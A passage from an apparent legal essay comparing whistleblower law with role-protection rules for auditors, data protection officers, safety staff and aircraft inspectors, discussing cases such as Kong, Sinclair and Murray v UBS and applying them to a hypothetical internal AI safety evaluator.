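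This is a good answer for awards but a weaker one for protection. The federal condition applies only to reports made in the normal course of duties, so an investigator can still avoid it by reporting outside that course. That gives her a reason to escalate, but after *Farrington* she cannot be confident that even a report to another agency will count as outside her normal duties.

The notice rule, like the test in *Johnson*, the information-technology manager's case, is also easy to satisfy on paper. If auditors routinely write "possible fraud", managers will stop treating it as a warning. If courts respond by requiring a more demanding step, such as a letter to the government, auditors will again be under pressure to escalate. The same difficulty arises with any condition that depends on the auditor's behaviour, because a step easy enough not to distort her work is also easy enough to become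 a formality.

Asking about the employer's motive avoids this, because the auditor does not have to change how she reports. But some genuine victims will be unable to prove their case. If a manager emails an auditor to ask her to soften a finding, and dismisses her when she refuses, she has good evidence of his motive. But if he reads the finding, says nothing, and six months later gives her a poor rating for "communication", she may have little evidence beyond the timing.

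## The view that the role itself should be protected

Most of the laws described so far apply only after someone has made a report. Supporters of role protection argue that this is often too late, because an employer who wants to avoid a bad finding has the most to gain by acting before anyone makes one. They want the law to protect the oversight work itself.

Suppose the invented evaluator's managers expect the new model to do badly in the biological-risk test. Before she runs it, they could drop the test from her plan, refuse her access to the version they intend to release, press her to sign off on results from an older version, or move her to another team. After any of these, there would be no score of 7 and no test report, so she would have nothing to disclose. In most places, whistleblower law would then give her no claim.

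California leaves a smaller gap than most states. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation of the law, and those whose employer retaliates because it believes they may disclose something. Her refusal to sign off might be protected, and the transfer might count as retaliation if she could prove that her managers feared her report. But if they dropped the test to save two weeks, they have not retaliated against her, even though the company still releases a model that nobody has properly tested.

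Role protection would also spare her several arguments that defeat whistleblower claims by oversight staff. She would not have to show that her report revealed a violation, that she sent it to the right person, or that she went beyond her job duties, because the law would protect the work itself. She would still have to show that the company acted against her for doing that work. Legislatures have written such rules for privacy officers, workplace safety staff, aircraft inspectors and the compliance heads of large online platforms.

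### Data protection officers in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection officer in public bodies and in companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data. The officer advises the organisation on privacy law, checks whether it complies and deals with the regulator.

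Article 38(3) requires the organisation to make sure that the officer receives no instructions about how to carry out these tasks. It must not dismiss or penalise her "for performing" them, and she reports directly to the highest level of management. Whistleblower laws usually lack the ban on instructions, which should prevent a company from telling its officer to leave a database out of an audit, even if she has found nothing wrong with the database and nobody has threatened her job. Article 38 also requires the organisation to give her the resources and access to data she needs for her tasks.

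The leading case on the dismissal rule is *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. LH became head of legal affairs at Leistritz, a German company, in January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was going to outsource its legal and data protection work.

German law goes further than the GDPR. A company that has to appoint a data protection officer can end her employment only for a cause serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after she leaves the role. The German courts held that a reorganisation was not such a cause. The company could then win only if the GDPR barred national law from being stricter than Article 38(3).

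The CJEU held that it did not. Member states may give officers more protection than the GDPR does, provided this does not defeat the regulation's aims. Such protection would defeat them if it prevented a company from dismissing an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or did not carry out her tasks as the regulation requires.

The court also explained that Article 38(3) forbids any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts her at a disadvantage or penalises her, where the decision relates to the performance of her tasks. Unlike most whistleblower laws, it applies equally to an employee and to an outsider working under a service contract. But the court added that the provision was not meant to govern the whole employment relationship.

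LH therefore won because of German law. Under the GDPR alone, she would have had to show that the reorganisation was connected with how she did her work as data protection officer, and a company that really is outsourcing a department has a good answer to that. The German rule is much easier for an officer to use because it forbids dismissal for any reason except a serious one, so she does not have to prove her employer's motive.

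The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) concerned removal from the role, not from employment. FC had worked for X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, which represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB and related companies also made him their data protection officer. In December 2017 they removed him from that role at the request of Thuringia's state data protection regulator. X-FAB argued that one person could not hold both positions without a conflict of interest. FC won in the lower German courts.

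The court again accepted that national law may require just cause for dismissal. But it held that such a law must not keep an officer in place if a conflict of interests prevents him from working independently. The National Law Review explains that an officer has a conflict if his other duties involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data, and that each case depends on its circumstances. The court left the German courts to decide whether FC had such a conflict.

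*X-FAB* shows that independence also limits the officer. He may have to give up other work he values, and Article 38(5) binds him to secrecy about his tasks. Those tasks include cooperating with the regulator, so the GDPR probably protects an officer who answers the regulator's questions about a problem. An officer who gave the same information to a newspaper would be acting outside his tasks and would need a whistleblower law for protection.

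### Designated safety staff in Britain

Section 100(1)(a) of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees whom the employer has designated to carry out activities that prevent or reduce risks to health and safety at work. Dismissing such an employee is automatically unfair if the main reason is that she carried out those activities or proposed to. Section 44 gives similar protection against treatment short of dismissal.

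Carl Sinclair's case concerned a safety supervisor who annoyed the people around him. Trackwork, a railway engineering company, hired him in October 2018 to supervise track maintenance and told him to introduce a stricter safety procedure, but did not tell the people he supervised about it. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr C Sinclair v Trackwork Ltd* (2019), he visited a site in Liverpool within three weeks of starting and found that the team had not held a safety briefing. A colleague told him that two-man gangs did not do them. Sinclair reported this to his manager, who told him to make sure the team followed the procedure.

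Twelve of the fourteen people who worked under that manager eventually complained about Sinclair. Some of their complaints were about his personal behaviour, and one was that he was too concerned about safe systems of work. Trackwork dismissed him in December, after about ten weeks. British law then required two years' service for an ordinary unfair-dismissal claim, but not for a safety or whistleblowing claim.

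He lost at first. The judge had "a great deal of sympathy" for him and found that he had only done what the company asked, but decided that Trackwork had dismissed him because its workforce was upset, not because he had carried out safety work.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr C Sinclair v Trackwork Ltd* (2021) reversed that decision. Colleagues often resist safety work, and the appeal judge thought the protection would be worthless if an employer could dismiss someone because of that resistance. The upset was a predictable result of introducing a new safety system, so on these facts it was not "properly separable" from the work. The judge replaced the original finding with one in Sinclair's favour and sent the case back for a decision on his remedy.

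The protection still has limits. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said an employee could lose it by acting in a way that was malicious, wholly unreasonable or irrelevant to the task. It relied on *Goodwin v Cabletel* (1998), in which an employee responsible for subcontractors' safety took a hard line with one of them. His employer preferred a softer approach and took the responsibility away, and he resigned. The appeal tribunal in that case rejected the idea that the law protects safety work but not the way an employee does it. If an employer could always say it objected only to the tone, few safety officers would have any protection.

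This reasoning would have helped Robinson, the Morgan Stanley auditor. Under *Sinclair*, a British tribunal would at least have to ask whether the complaints from people she had audited were simply a reaction to the audits.

*Sinclair* is weaker evidence that whistleblower law fails safety staff. The appeal judge took the separability test from a whistleblowing case, so both kinds of claim can depend on the same argument. Sinclair had also claimed that Trackwork dismissed him for making protected disclosures. The first judge rejected that claim for the same reason as the safety claim, and Sinclair did not appeal that decision, so nobody knows whether he could have won that claim too.

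### Aircraft inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of some aircraft manufacturers, most notably Boeing, decide on its behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet the rules. The arrangement is called organization designation authorization (ODA), and the employees are called ODA unit members. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress reformed the system in 2020 and made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with these employees.

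Section 44742 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, reproduced by FindLaw, prohibits supervisory employees of companies that make transport category airplanes, a class that includes airliners, from interfering with an ODA unit member's work. Interference can be "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was intended to improperly influence that work. It can also be duties outside the ODA unit that conflict with the member's authorised functions.

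A whistleblower law would rarely cover that second form. If a manager makes an inspector responsible for keeping a production line on schedule, she may approve parts too quickly even though no one has threatened her. She has made no report, and the manager may not have meant to punish her. Under Section 44742, the conflicting duty itself can count as interference.

The first form is narrow. A manager who shouts at an inspector has probably interfered with her work, but one who politely tells her every morning that her test is delaying a delivery may not have done anything blatant or egregious. The definition also doesn't clearly cover quietly transferring her to another department.

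Enforcement depends largely on the manufacturer and the government. A unit member must promptly report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the report and its findings to the FAA. The supervisor personally faces a civil penalty for each violation, which deters managers who might not mind the company paying damages. But the section does not give the unit member a claim of her own, so if she loses her job, she has to find another law that covers her.

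### Boards that control removal

The EU's Digital Services Act is more procedural. Article 41 (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The function must have enough authority and resources, and access to the company's management body, usually the board. Its officers organise the company's independent audits, cooperate with regulators, and check that the company identifies and reduces the risks its service creates.

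The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body. The company cannot remove her without that body's prior approval. This stops the manager of a product from removing her for delaying a launch, but the management body can still do so, since Article 41 does not say what counts as a good reason for removal. Article 41 also does not protect the compliance officers under her from removal.

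Internal auditors have a similar arrangement, mostly through professional standards. The usual rule is that the board, not management alone, approves the appointment and removal of the chief auditor. The profession's 2017 standards gave this as an example of how a chief auditor should report to the board. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board gives the audit function its mandate and should appoint a temporary replacement if the chief auditor's post falls vacant. These standards took effect in January 2025, according to BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*.

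These standards are less strict than a statute. Their "essential conditions" set out what boards and senior managers should do, but the chief auditor may agree with them that a condition is unnecessary if she records the reasons and what will replace it. If she disagrees, she can conclude that the audit function does not meet the standards and document why. An outside assessor can read her explanation, but it will not get her reinstated if she is dismissed. An auditor whose board wants to drop a condition also has to raise her objection with the people who decide whether she keeps her job.

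| Rule | Who has protection | What it forbids | What the employer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 38(3) | The data protection officer, whether an employee or a contractor | Instructions about her tasks, and dismissal or penalties for performing them | Remove an officer who is unqualified, fails in her tasks or has a conflict of interests |
| Employment Rights Act, section 100(1)(a) | Employees designated to do health and safety work | Dismissal for doing that work | Dismiss for malicious or wholly unreasonable conduct, or for something separate from the work |
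| 49 U.S.C. 44742 | ODA unit members at makers of large aircraft | Threats, harassment and conflicting duties | Apply pressure that is not blatant, and manage other aspects of the job |
| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | The head of compliance | Removal without the management body's approval | Remove her for any reason that body accepts |
| Audit standards | The chief auditor | Removal by management alone | Remove her with the board's approval |

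### Weak officers, junior staff and evidence of results

The obvious objection is that role protection makes it too hard to remove people who are bad at the job. Some German legal writers have similarly argued that the rule in *Leistritz* puts companies under economic pressure to keep an officer for a long time after appointing her. The facts of the case partly support them, since LH had been in the role for less than six months when the company tried to dismiss her, and her protection did not require a finding that she was good at it.

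But the objection is mainly to the German rule. Article 38(3) lets a company dismiss an incompetent officer, and the CJEU has twice said that national law must not prevent this. The more difficult problem is proof. If an officer advises against a profitable project for legal reasons that her employer thinks are wrong, whether she performed her task or failed in it depends on who is right about the law. A court has to decide that before it can say whether her dismissal was lawful, much as it has to decide whether an auditor's last three reports were careless.

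Strict protection may also discourage companies from creating the role. A company that isn't legally required to have a safety officer might not appoint one if it couldn't easily dismiss them. Germany limits this problem by applying its just-cause rule only where the appointment is mandatory.

Another weakness is that several of these rules protect only the person at the top. Article 38(3) covers the data protection officer but not a junior analyst who examines databases for her. Likewise, the rules for compliance heads and chief auditors don't cover their staff. A company could therefore leave the head alone and pressure the people whose work she relies on. An independent head can resist this, but she may also be the one who asks a junior tester to soften a result.

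Britain and the United States have shown that a wider rule is possible. Britain's section 100(1)(a) covered Sinclair, a supervisor with no seniority, and the American section 44742 covers every member of an ODA unit. Both define the protected group by its members' work. The British rule, however, depends on the employer having designated the employee. Nobody disputed Sinclair's designation, but an employer that expects trouble could be vague about who is responsible for safety.

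The best available evidence of how role protection works in practice comes from the GDPR. In 2023, 25 European regulators investigated the position of data protection officers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, published the results in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most of the officers interviewed said they could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). But the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, says the problems in the report included conflicts of interests, lack of independence, insufficient resources and officers who did not report to management. Regulators had reprimanded some organisations.

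This is modest support, because an officer who answers a regulator's questions about her own employer may prefer to sound content. All the officers studied also have the protection, so the study cannot show how they would have fared without it. The problem of resources matters most here, because an employer can weaken an officer without dismissing her by giving her no staff and too little time. Article 38 forbids that too, but a lack of resources is harder to challenge in court than a dismissal.

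Court cases also provide little evidence of whether these rules deter employers from acting against their officers. LH and Sinclair both benefited from rules that protected their roles, but each had to go to court after losing a job. If the rules deterred other employers, those officers would have had no reason to sue.

### What a rule for internal evaluators would have to define

None of these rules fits internal evaluators at AI developers well. Section 100(1)(a) concerns health and safety at work, so it probably would not cover an evaluator who is worried about what the public might do with a model. The GDPR would cover her only if she were also the company's data protection officer, and the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines. A comparable rule for evaluators would have to settle several points on which the existing rules differ.

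The rule would need to define who counts as an evaluator. If it covered only people the company designated as evaluators, a developer could avoid it by calling its testers research engineers. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by defining covered employees by their responsibilities, though it protects their disclosures and not their role. A definition based on what people do would also cover junior testers, who are often the first to see a worrying result.

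A rule protecting the role would also need to list the protected tasks. Any list would include running tests and recording scores. Choosing which tests to run is more contentious, because it affects the budget and the release date. A complete ban on instructions, like the one in the GDPR, would prevent the developer from telling an evaluator to test the model it is about to release before the one it plans for next year. A narrower rule could let managers set priorities and add tests, but forbid them to change a score or drop a test that the company's published framework requires.

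The list of forbidden acts matters just as much, since dismissal is only the most visible of them. An employer could keep the hypothetical evaluator from doing her work without changing her job, pay or title, either by removing her access to the final version of a model or by giving her two days for a test that takes two weeks. The rule would have to forbid both, with an exception for genuine security reasons. For example, an evaluator who copies a model's weights onto a personal laptop should lose her access, whatever she was testing.

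*X-FAB* suggests that conflicts of interest would be a particular difficulty. Many people are good at testing a model because they helped build it. A rule that excluded everyone involved in development might leave a small and less expert protected group, while a rule with no exclusions could let evaluators judge their own work or have bonuses that depend on the release date. Section 44742 offers a compromise by barring only duties that conflict with the protected work.

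Finally, someone has to enforce the rule. Board approval would stop a product manager from removing an evaluator, but in the invented case the board might want the release as much as he does. The law could require the developer to tell a regulator whenever it removes or reassigns the head of its evaluation team, which would at least make a removal just before a release hard to hide. Personal penalties would deter some supervisors. The evaluator would also need her own legal claim to get her job back.

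The legal researcher Jonas Schuett has applied the audit model to AI developers, arguing that companies building the most advanced systems need an internal audit function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. That would give the chief auditor a secure way to reach the directors, but it would not by itself protect a tester several levels below. The hypothetical evaluator would also still need whistleblower law, because her letter to the Attorney General was not part of her job and a rule that protected only her role would not cover it.

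## Can an employer still dismiss a poor auditor?

Every law described so far allows an employer to dismiss an auditor in some circumstances. Robinson, the Morgan Stanley auditor, made a protected disclosure but lost her case because the Labor Department's review board found that the company had dismissed her for poor work. Even Germany's strict rule for data protection officers permits dismissal for a sufficiently serious cause.

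The dispute is about how a court can tell whether an auditor was dismissed for poor work or for unwelcome findings. An auditor's reports are her work, so an employer that resents a finding can always complain about how she reached it or presented it. Courts would leave auditors with little protection if they accepted that complaint too easily, but employers would have to keep people who do the job badly if courts never accepted it.

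### Ling Kong's audit

*Kong v Gulf International Bank* (Court of Appeal, 2022) is the leading British decision on this problem. Ling Kong joined the bank's British business in 2010 and became its head of financial audit in 2016. She received a rating of "outstanding" or "exceeded expectations" every year, although several colleagues found her fussy and inflexible.

In 2018 Kong audited an investment fund that dealt with companies instead of banks. The bank was using a standard contract meant for lending between banks, and Kong thought it lacked safeguards for this use, such as a requirement to check the underlying borrowers. Jenny Harding, the head of legal, had overseen the contract's introduction and thought Kong was wrong. When Kong circulated her draft report, Harding sent it back with extensive deletions and without the formal responses the audit process required.

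On 22 October Kong emailed Harding to ask why. Harding walked into Kong's office without knocking, already agitated. When Kong raised the contract again and questioned Harding's legal awareness of the problem, Harding walked out and slammed the door. The next day Harding complained that Kong had questioned her professional integrity. Kong replied that she had no concern about Harding's integrity, but that the legal team's question about the contract was "a reflection of legal awareness". She said she had raised this privately because readers of the audit report might otherwise have doubted Harding's competence.

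Kong had sent a blind copy of the email to her own manager in Bahrain. He rated her highly, but spent more than an hour on the phone telling her that the email was unacceptable and urging her to apologise. She met Harding on 24 October and believed they had settled the matter, though she did not apologise. Harding rejected mediation and told colleagues that working with Kong would be difficult.

In November the chief executive and the head of human resources, who were already considering dismissing Kong, travelled to Bahrain to see her manager, and he agreed to the dismissal. Five days later the bank issued the final audit report, which still included the finding about the contract. The report rated the controls "Generally Unsatisfactory", a rating the British business had never received before. The bank dismissed Kong on 3 December 2018.

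### Why her whistleblowing claim failed

The bank accepted that Kong had made protected disclosures and did not argue that she was merely doing her job as an auditor. The case therefore depended on why it had dismissed her. Under section 103A of the Employment Rights Act, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the only or main reason for it was a protected disclosure.

In *Ms L Kong v Gulf International Bank (UK) Limited* (2020), the Employment Tribunal upheld Kong's ordinary claim for unfair dismissal but rejected her whistleblowing claim. The bank admitted that its procedure had been unfair, and the tribunal found the decision unfair in substance too. It also ruled that her part in the quarrel with Harding did not justify reducing her compensation. The whistleblowing claim failed because the tribunal found that the bank had dismissed her mainly for questioning Harding's competence. The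 people who decided to dismiss her had not looked at the audit findings behind the quarrel.

Another of the tribunal's findings makes this distinction look weak. Kong also brought a claim over Harding's own behaviour towards her. The tribunal held in that claim that her criticism of Harding was inseparable from the disclosure, because anyone who said the contract was unsuitable was implying that the lawyer responsible had missed something. Kong would have won that claim if she had brought it in time. The tribunal thus treated the same criticism as part of the disclosure when Harding reacted to it, but as separate misconduct when the chief executive did.

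The Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed Kong's appeal in 2021, as did the Court of Appeal in July 2022. Lady Justice Simler saw no inconsistency, because different people had made the two decisions for different reasons. Harding objected to the finding itself, while the others believed that Kong had treated a senior colleague insensitively. Whether the tribunal agreed with them did not matter for this claim. Kong could have reported the problem without spelling out the criticism.

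Lawyers use the term "separability" for the question of whether an employer can distinguish a disclosure from the conduct around it. An employee who fills a genuine complaint of discrimination with racial abuse, or insists on making it by ringing the managing director at home at 3 am, can expect discipline for the abuse or the call. *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011) was a harder case. Nurses correctly reported that a colleague was overstating his qualifications, and kept pressing the point when he stayed in his job. Relations at their clinic broke down, and the health service moved the nurses rather than him. They lost because the tribunal accepted that the employer had acted to end the conflict.

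The whistleblowing charity Protect intervened in Kong's appeal and proposed a stricter test. A tribunal would first identify the conduct the employer objected to, then ask whether it was a feature or consequence of the disclosure. If so, the employer could normally rely on that conduct only if it amounted to wholly unreasonable behaviour or serious misconduct. Protect cited *Sinclair*, the railway safety supervisor's case, where the appeal judge had used similar language. The court refused to set any such threshold. It held that phrases like "wholly unreasonable" in earlier cases illustrated the distinction but did not define it.

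The judges warned tribunals to examine an employer's explanation closely when the whistleblower has behaved well. They also thought employers could seldom treat the upset a disclosure causes, or the criticism inherent in it, as a separate reason for dismissal.

### Does *Kong* leave auditors exposed?

Protect's *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022) argues that an employer can now dismiss someone who raised a concern reasonably, as long as it sincerely dislikes how they raised it. In the statement, Kong asks who can win a case like hers if a blameless whistleblower cannot.

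Auditors have particular reason to worry, because criticising colleagues is their work. Withers' *The well-mannered whistleblower* (2022), a law firm's commentary on the case, observes that internal auditors and compliance staff are there to call out wrongdoing. When an auditor reports that a safeguard failed, she is usually also reporting that somebody designed it badly or ignored it, and she may be unable to explain the failure without mentioning that person. She has to criticise colleagues several times a year, whereas an ordinary whistleblower may do so once in a career, and each time her employer can treat the criticism as a problem of tone.

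Kong's attempt at tact also counted against her. She kept the remark about legal awareness out of the circulated report to protect Harding, and the bank then relied on the private email. If she had put the same criticism in the report, with evidence, the bank would probably have found it harder to call it personal misconduct. Auditors who learn from her case will put more of their criticism in formal reports, which is worse for the colleagues they criticise.

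Lord Justice Underhill, who also sat on the appeal, denied that the decision created a general gap in whistleblower protection. He said the tribunal had made a finding of fact that the evidence allowed. Another tribunal could hear similar evidence, disbelieve the managers and rule for the auditor. The bank's barristers, Siddall and Anderson (2022), attach more importance to the case in *Kong in the Court of Appeal*, calling it one of the most significant whistleblowing cases in recent years.

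The court was right that some line is necessary, since an auditor should not be able to insult people just by attaching the insults to a finding. But Protect's test is better for oversight staff. Under that test, the remark about legal awareness would have counted as a consequence of the finding about the contract. Kong would probably have won, because although the bank called her approach "entirely unacceptable", the tribunal found that she had not raised the point unreasonably. Employers would have to put up with some tactless auditors, but that seems reasonable, because they could still dismiss an abusive one, or one whose audits were wrong.

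Kong's win on ordinary unfair dismissal only partly made up for losing her claim of dismissal over whistleblowing. She valued her losses at up to £2.6 million, and British law at the time capped compensation for ordinary unfair dismissal but not for dismissal over whistleblowing. A new auditor dismissed after ten weeks, as Sinclair was, would not have had the service needed for an ordinary claim and so, on the tribunal's reasoning, would have had no claim.

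Suppose the invented AI evaluator worked in Britain and told the release meeting that the product manager did not understand the company's own safety framework. The company could say it dismissed her for belittling a colleague, and *Kong* would help it if the managers honestly saw the remark that way. She would be safer saying that the framework requires extra safeguards for scores above 5 and that the model scored 7, which would make the manager's mistake just as obvious.

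### The same dismissal under different standards

Kong had to satisfy the "principal reason" standard. American statutes use other causation standards, and the outcome can depend on the standard when an employer has both a good and a bad reason for a dismissal.

Suppose an auditor has missed deadlines for a year and has also accurately reported that her manager approved improper payments. The manager dismisses her, partly because of the report but mostly because of the missed deadlines. The table shows whether she wins her retaliation claim, assuming the report was a protected disclosure.

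| What the evidence shows | Principal reason (British dismissal claims) | Contributing factor, with the employer's same-action defence (Sarbanes-Oxley) | But-for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the report, he would have kept her | She loses | She wins | She wins |
| He would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone | She loses | She loses, if the employer proves this by clear and convincing evidence | She loses |
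| Nobody can tell what he would have done | She loses | She wins | She loses |

An employer can still dismiss a poor auditor, mainly because of the same-action defence, which succeeds if the employer proves that it would have dismissed her even if she had not made her report. If the company has recorded the auditor's missed deadlines and has dismissed other people for missing as many, it has a good defence even if her manager also resented the report.

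The last row shows why the burden of proof matters. Uncertainty about the manager's thinking counts against the employee under a but-for standard, but against the employer under Sarbanes-Oxley. The employer knows more about how it made the decision and holds most of the documents.

The first row is more surprising because a principal-reason test can be harder for an employee than but-for causation, which lawyers usually describe as the hardest test. A report can lead a manager to dismiss an employee instead of giving a warning, without being the main reason for the dismissal.

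These comparisons work because deadlines have nothing to do with the report. Kong's facts are harder to fit into the table. Under a but-for standard, a court might ask whether the bank would have dismissed her if she had never reported the problem with the contract. It almost certainly would not have, since nobody had considered dismissing her before the quarrel, and there would have been no quarrel without the report. The bank would reply that the court should imagine her making the same report without criticising Harding. She would probably have kept her job in that case too, which suggests that the criticism caused the dismissal.

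The same-action defence raises the same difficulty, because the bank would have to prove what it would have done without the protected activity, and that depends on whether the activity includes the remark about Harding's legal awareness. A more generous causation standard therefore helps an auditor whose alleged faults are separate from her findings. But when the employer objects to how she presented a finding, the court must first decide how much of what she said is protected.

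### The lower British test that Kong missed

British law is more generous to employees over treatment short of dismissal. The employee wins if the disclosure had a material influence on the treatment, meaning more than a trivial one. She can also use this standard for a dismissal if she sues the individual managers who took part in it, and the employer is then normally liable alongside them.

Kong had sued only the bank. On the second day of the hearing, the Employment Tribunal pointed out the problem, and she asked to add the chief executive and the head of human resources to her claim. She said she had relied on her former solicitors' advice and had not wanted to make the case personal. The tribunal refused, partly because this would have been a new claim raising a different question about the managers' reasons.

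The change might not have helped her, since the tribunal later found that her disclosures had not motivated those managers. Her claim about Harding was more promising. The tribunal found that Harding had complained to colleagues partly because of the disclosures, and that these complaints were a material part of why the bank dismissed Kong. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal ruled that an employee can recover losses from a dismissal caused by a colleague's earlier retaliation, within the usual limits on damages. But the normal deadline was three months, and Kong filed her claim more than six months after the quarrel, which may have hurt her case more than the principal-reason test did.

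### *Murray v. UBS*

The most important recent American case on causation concerned Trevor Murray, whom UBS hired in 2011 to write research on securities backed by commercial mortgages. Federal rules required him to work independently of the bank's traders, whose business his conclusions affected, so his job resembled an auditor's. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to publish reports that supported their business.

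Murray's supervisor told him to keep the trading desk happy, according to the dissent in the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The supervisor had given Murray a strong performance review, but he also suggested to his own boss that UBS dismiss Murray or move him to the desk, where the independence rules would no longer apply. The desk would not take him, and UBS dismissed him in early 2012. *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (Wiessner, 2025) reports that the bank has said the dismissal was part of a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs.

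Murray sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. A jury found for him in December 2017, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, and awarded him $903,300. In 2022 the Second Circuit set the verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they could find for Murray only if UBS had acted with retaliatory intent.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) rejected that requirement. An employee still has to prove that his report contributed to the decision, but not that anyone bore him ill will. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) quotes the Court as saying that employers should not base personnel decisions on protected whistleblowing, "not even a little bit". An auditor can therefore win even if the manager who dismissed her likes her and did so because important clients dislike her reports.

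This puts auditors at listed companies in a better position than federal investigators, who often have to prove an improper motive. It also means employers must rely on the same-action defence, because showing that a manager felt no hostility does not show that he would have dismissed the auditor anyway.

Despite the Supreme Court's ruling, the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict in February 2025, accepting a different UBS objection by two votes to one. The trial judge had told the jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. Appeals courts across the country had described the standard in similar words, but the majority found that wording too broad for jury instructions in a Sarbanes-Oxley case.

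It reasoned that "tended to" might let jurors find for Murray because whistleblowing tends to get people dismissed, even if it had no effect on his dismissal, and that "affect in any way" might cover influences that did not make dismissal more likely. For example, a company that consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower has let the whistleblowing affect how it proceeds, but not necessarily whether it dismisses him. The majority held that the report must actually cause or help to cause the dismissal.

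Judge Myrna Pérez dissented. She thought no reasonable juror would read the instruction in either of these ways, and noted that neither side had argued at trial about what generally happens to whistleblowers. The jurors' question to the judge was about who at UBS contributed to the decision. She has the better argument about this jury, but the majority's definition is sensible for future cases and is still much easier to satisfy than a but-for test.

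The majority also contrasted Sarbanes-Oxley with the Whistleblower Protection Act, whose more generous rule on knowledge and timing had worried the court in *Huffman*. An auditor suing under Sarbanes-Oxley in New York can still use the timing of her dismissal as evidence, but she must persuade the jury that one of her reports actually helped cause it.

On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined Murray's request to restore the broader definition, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). A federal judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026. The parties reached an agreement in principle the following month, as Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) reports, and the judge dismissed the case. Fourteen years after Murray lost his job, no verdict stands on whether UBS retaliated against him, but the Supreme Court's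 ruling on intent remains binding.

### How often employers press auditors to change findings

Surveys of the profession suggest that many employers mind what auditors find, so we can't assume that most disputes about dismissed auditors are about poor work.

The largest of these surveys, by the Internal Audit Foundation, covered more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries. CFO reports that 23 per cent said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a finding or report they believed was valid. Another 11 per cent preferred not to answer.

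Accounting Today reports that 29 per cent of chief audit executives and 20 per cent of ordinary staff said they had experienced pressure, but 5 per cent of chiefs and 14 per cent of staff declined to answer. If everyone who declined had experienced pressure, the figure would be 34 per cent for both groups. The survey therefore cannot establish that junior auditors are safer. This matters because several of the laws that protect an oversight role cover only the person in charge.

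A separate survey by Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller found higher figures among North American chief audit executives. The Journal of Accountancy puts the sample at 494. Nearly 55 per cent said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to the Wisconsin School of Business, where Rittenberg was a professor. The survey also found that 49 per cent had been ordered not to audit high-risk areas. Role protection is meant to protect auditors from this kind of pressure.

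While these surveys covered pressure, a smaller one in Australia covered punishment. King (2022), in *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’*, reports that 14 per cent of respondents at an Institute of Internal Auditors conference said they had suffered sanctions for an unfavourable report. The sanctions ranged from bullying by peers to dismissal, so the figure does not show how many lost their jobs. People forced out of auditing are also unlikely to attend an auditors' conference, which would make the result too low, but auditors with a grievance may have been keener to answer.

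All these figures depend on the auditors' own judgment that their findings were sound. Some managers would say they asked for changes because the evidence was weak, and some would be right. But a great many auditors would have to be mistaken to account for results this large. The results are hard to reconcile with the assumption in *Willis* that an inspector who does his job takes no personal risk.

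Another person can often repeat the work behind a disputed finding, which gives better evidence about it. If the company says the evaluator in our example tested the model carelessly, a colleague who does not know her result can run the same 10 tasks on the same version. A second score of 7 would seriously weaken the company's explanation. A score of 4 would support it, although an honest tester can also get an unlucky result. Repeating an audit costs more than repeating a model test, but a reviewer can at least check whether the files support the conclusions.

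### What figures on claims could show

Huang writes in *Protecting Internal Reporters After Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* that Sarbanes-Oxley claims often fail even when they reach federal court. She criticises the Act's procedural hurdles and courts' narrow interpretation of protected activity. These obstacles affect all employees, so a low success rate would not show that auditors are treated worse than other employees.

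Success rates are also hard to interpret because a low rate could mean that the law is too strict, that many claims are weak, or that employers settle the strong ones before a judge rules. Researchers could count Murray's case as a win, a loss or a settlement, since he won before a jury, lost the verdict twice on appeal and then settled.

The fear that protecting oversight staff will produce a flood of claims is easier to test, because legislatures have changed the law at known dates, but the judgments on both sides rely on prediction. Congress's 1992 reform for nuclear staff would be a poor test on its own, because it also lengthened the filing deadline and made claims easier to prove, which might have increased claims from all nuclear workers. California's 2013 decision to protect reports made as part of the job is more useful, because it dealt directly with the exclusion.

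A researcher would need the number of claims per worker among auditors, compliance staff and inspectors for several years before and after the change. She would then compare the trend with that in the same jobs in a state that kept the exclusion. If claims rose from 4 to 7 per 10,000 auditors in California and from 4 to 5 in the other state, the reform might account for about 2 of the 3 extra claims. Comparing auditors with other Californian employees would help rule out changes that made everyone in the state more likely to sue. The main obstacle is that claim records would have to identify each claimant's occupation.

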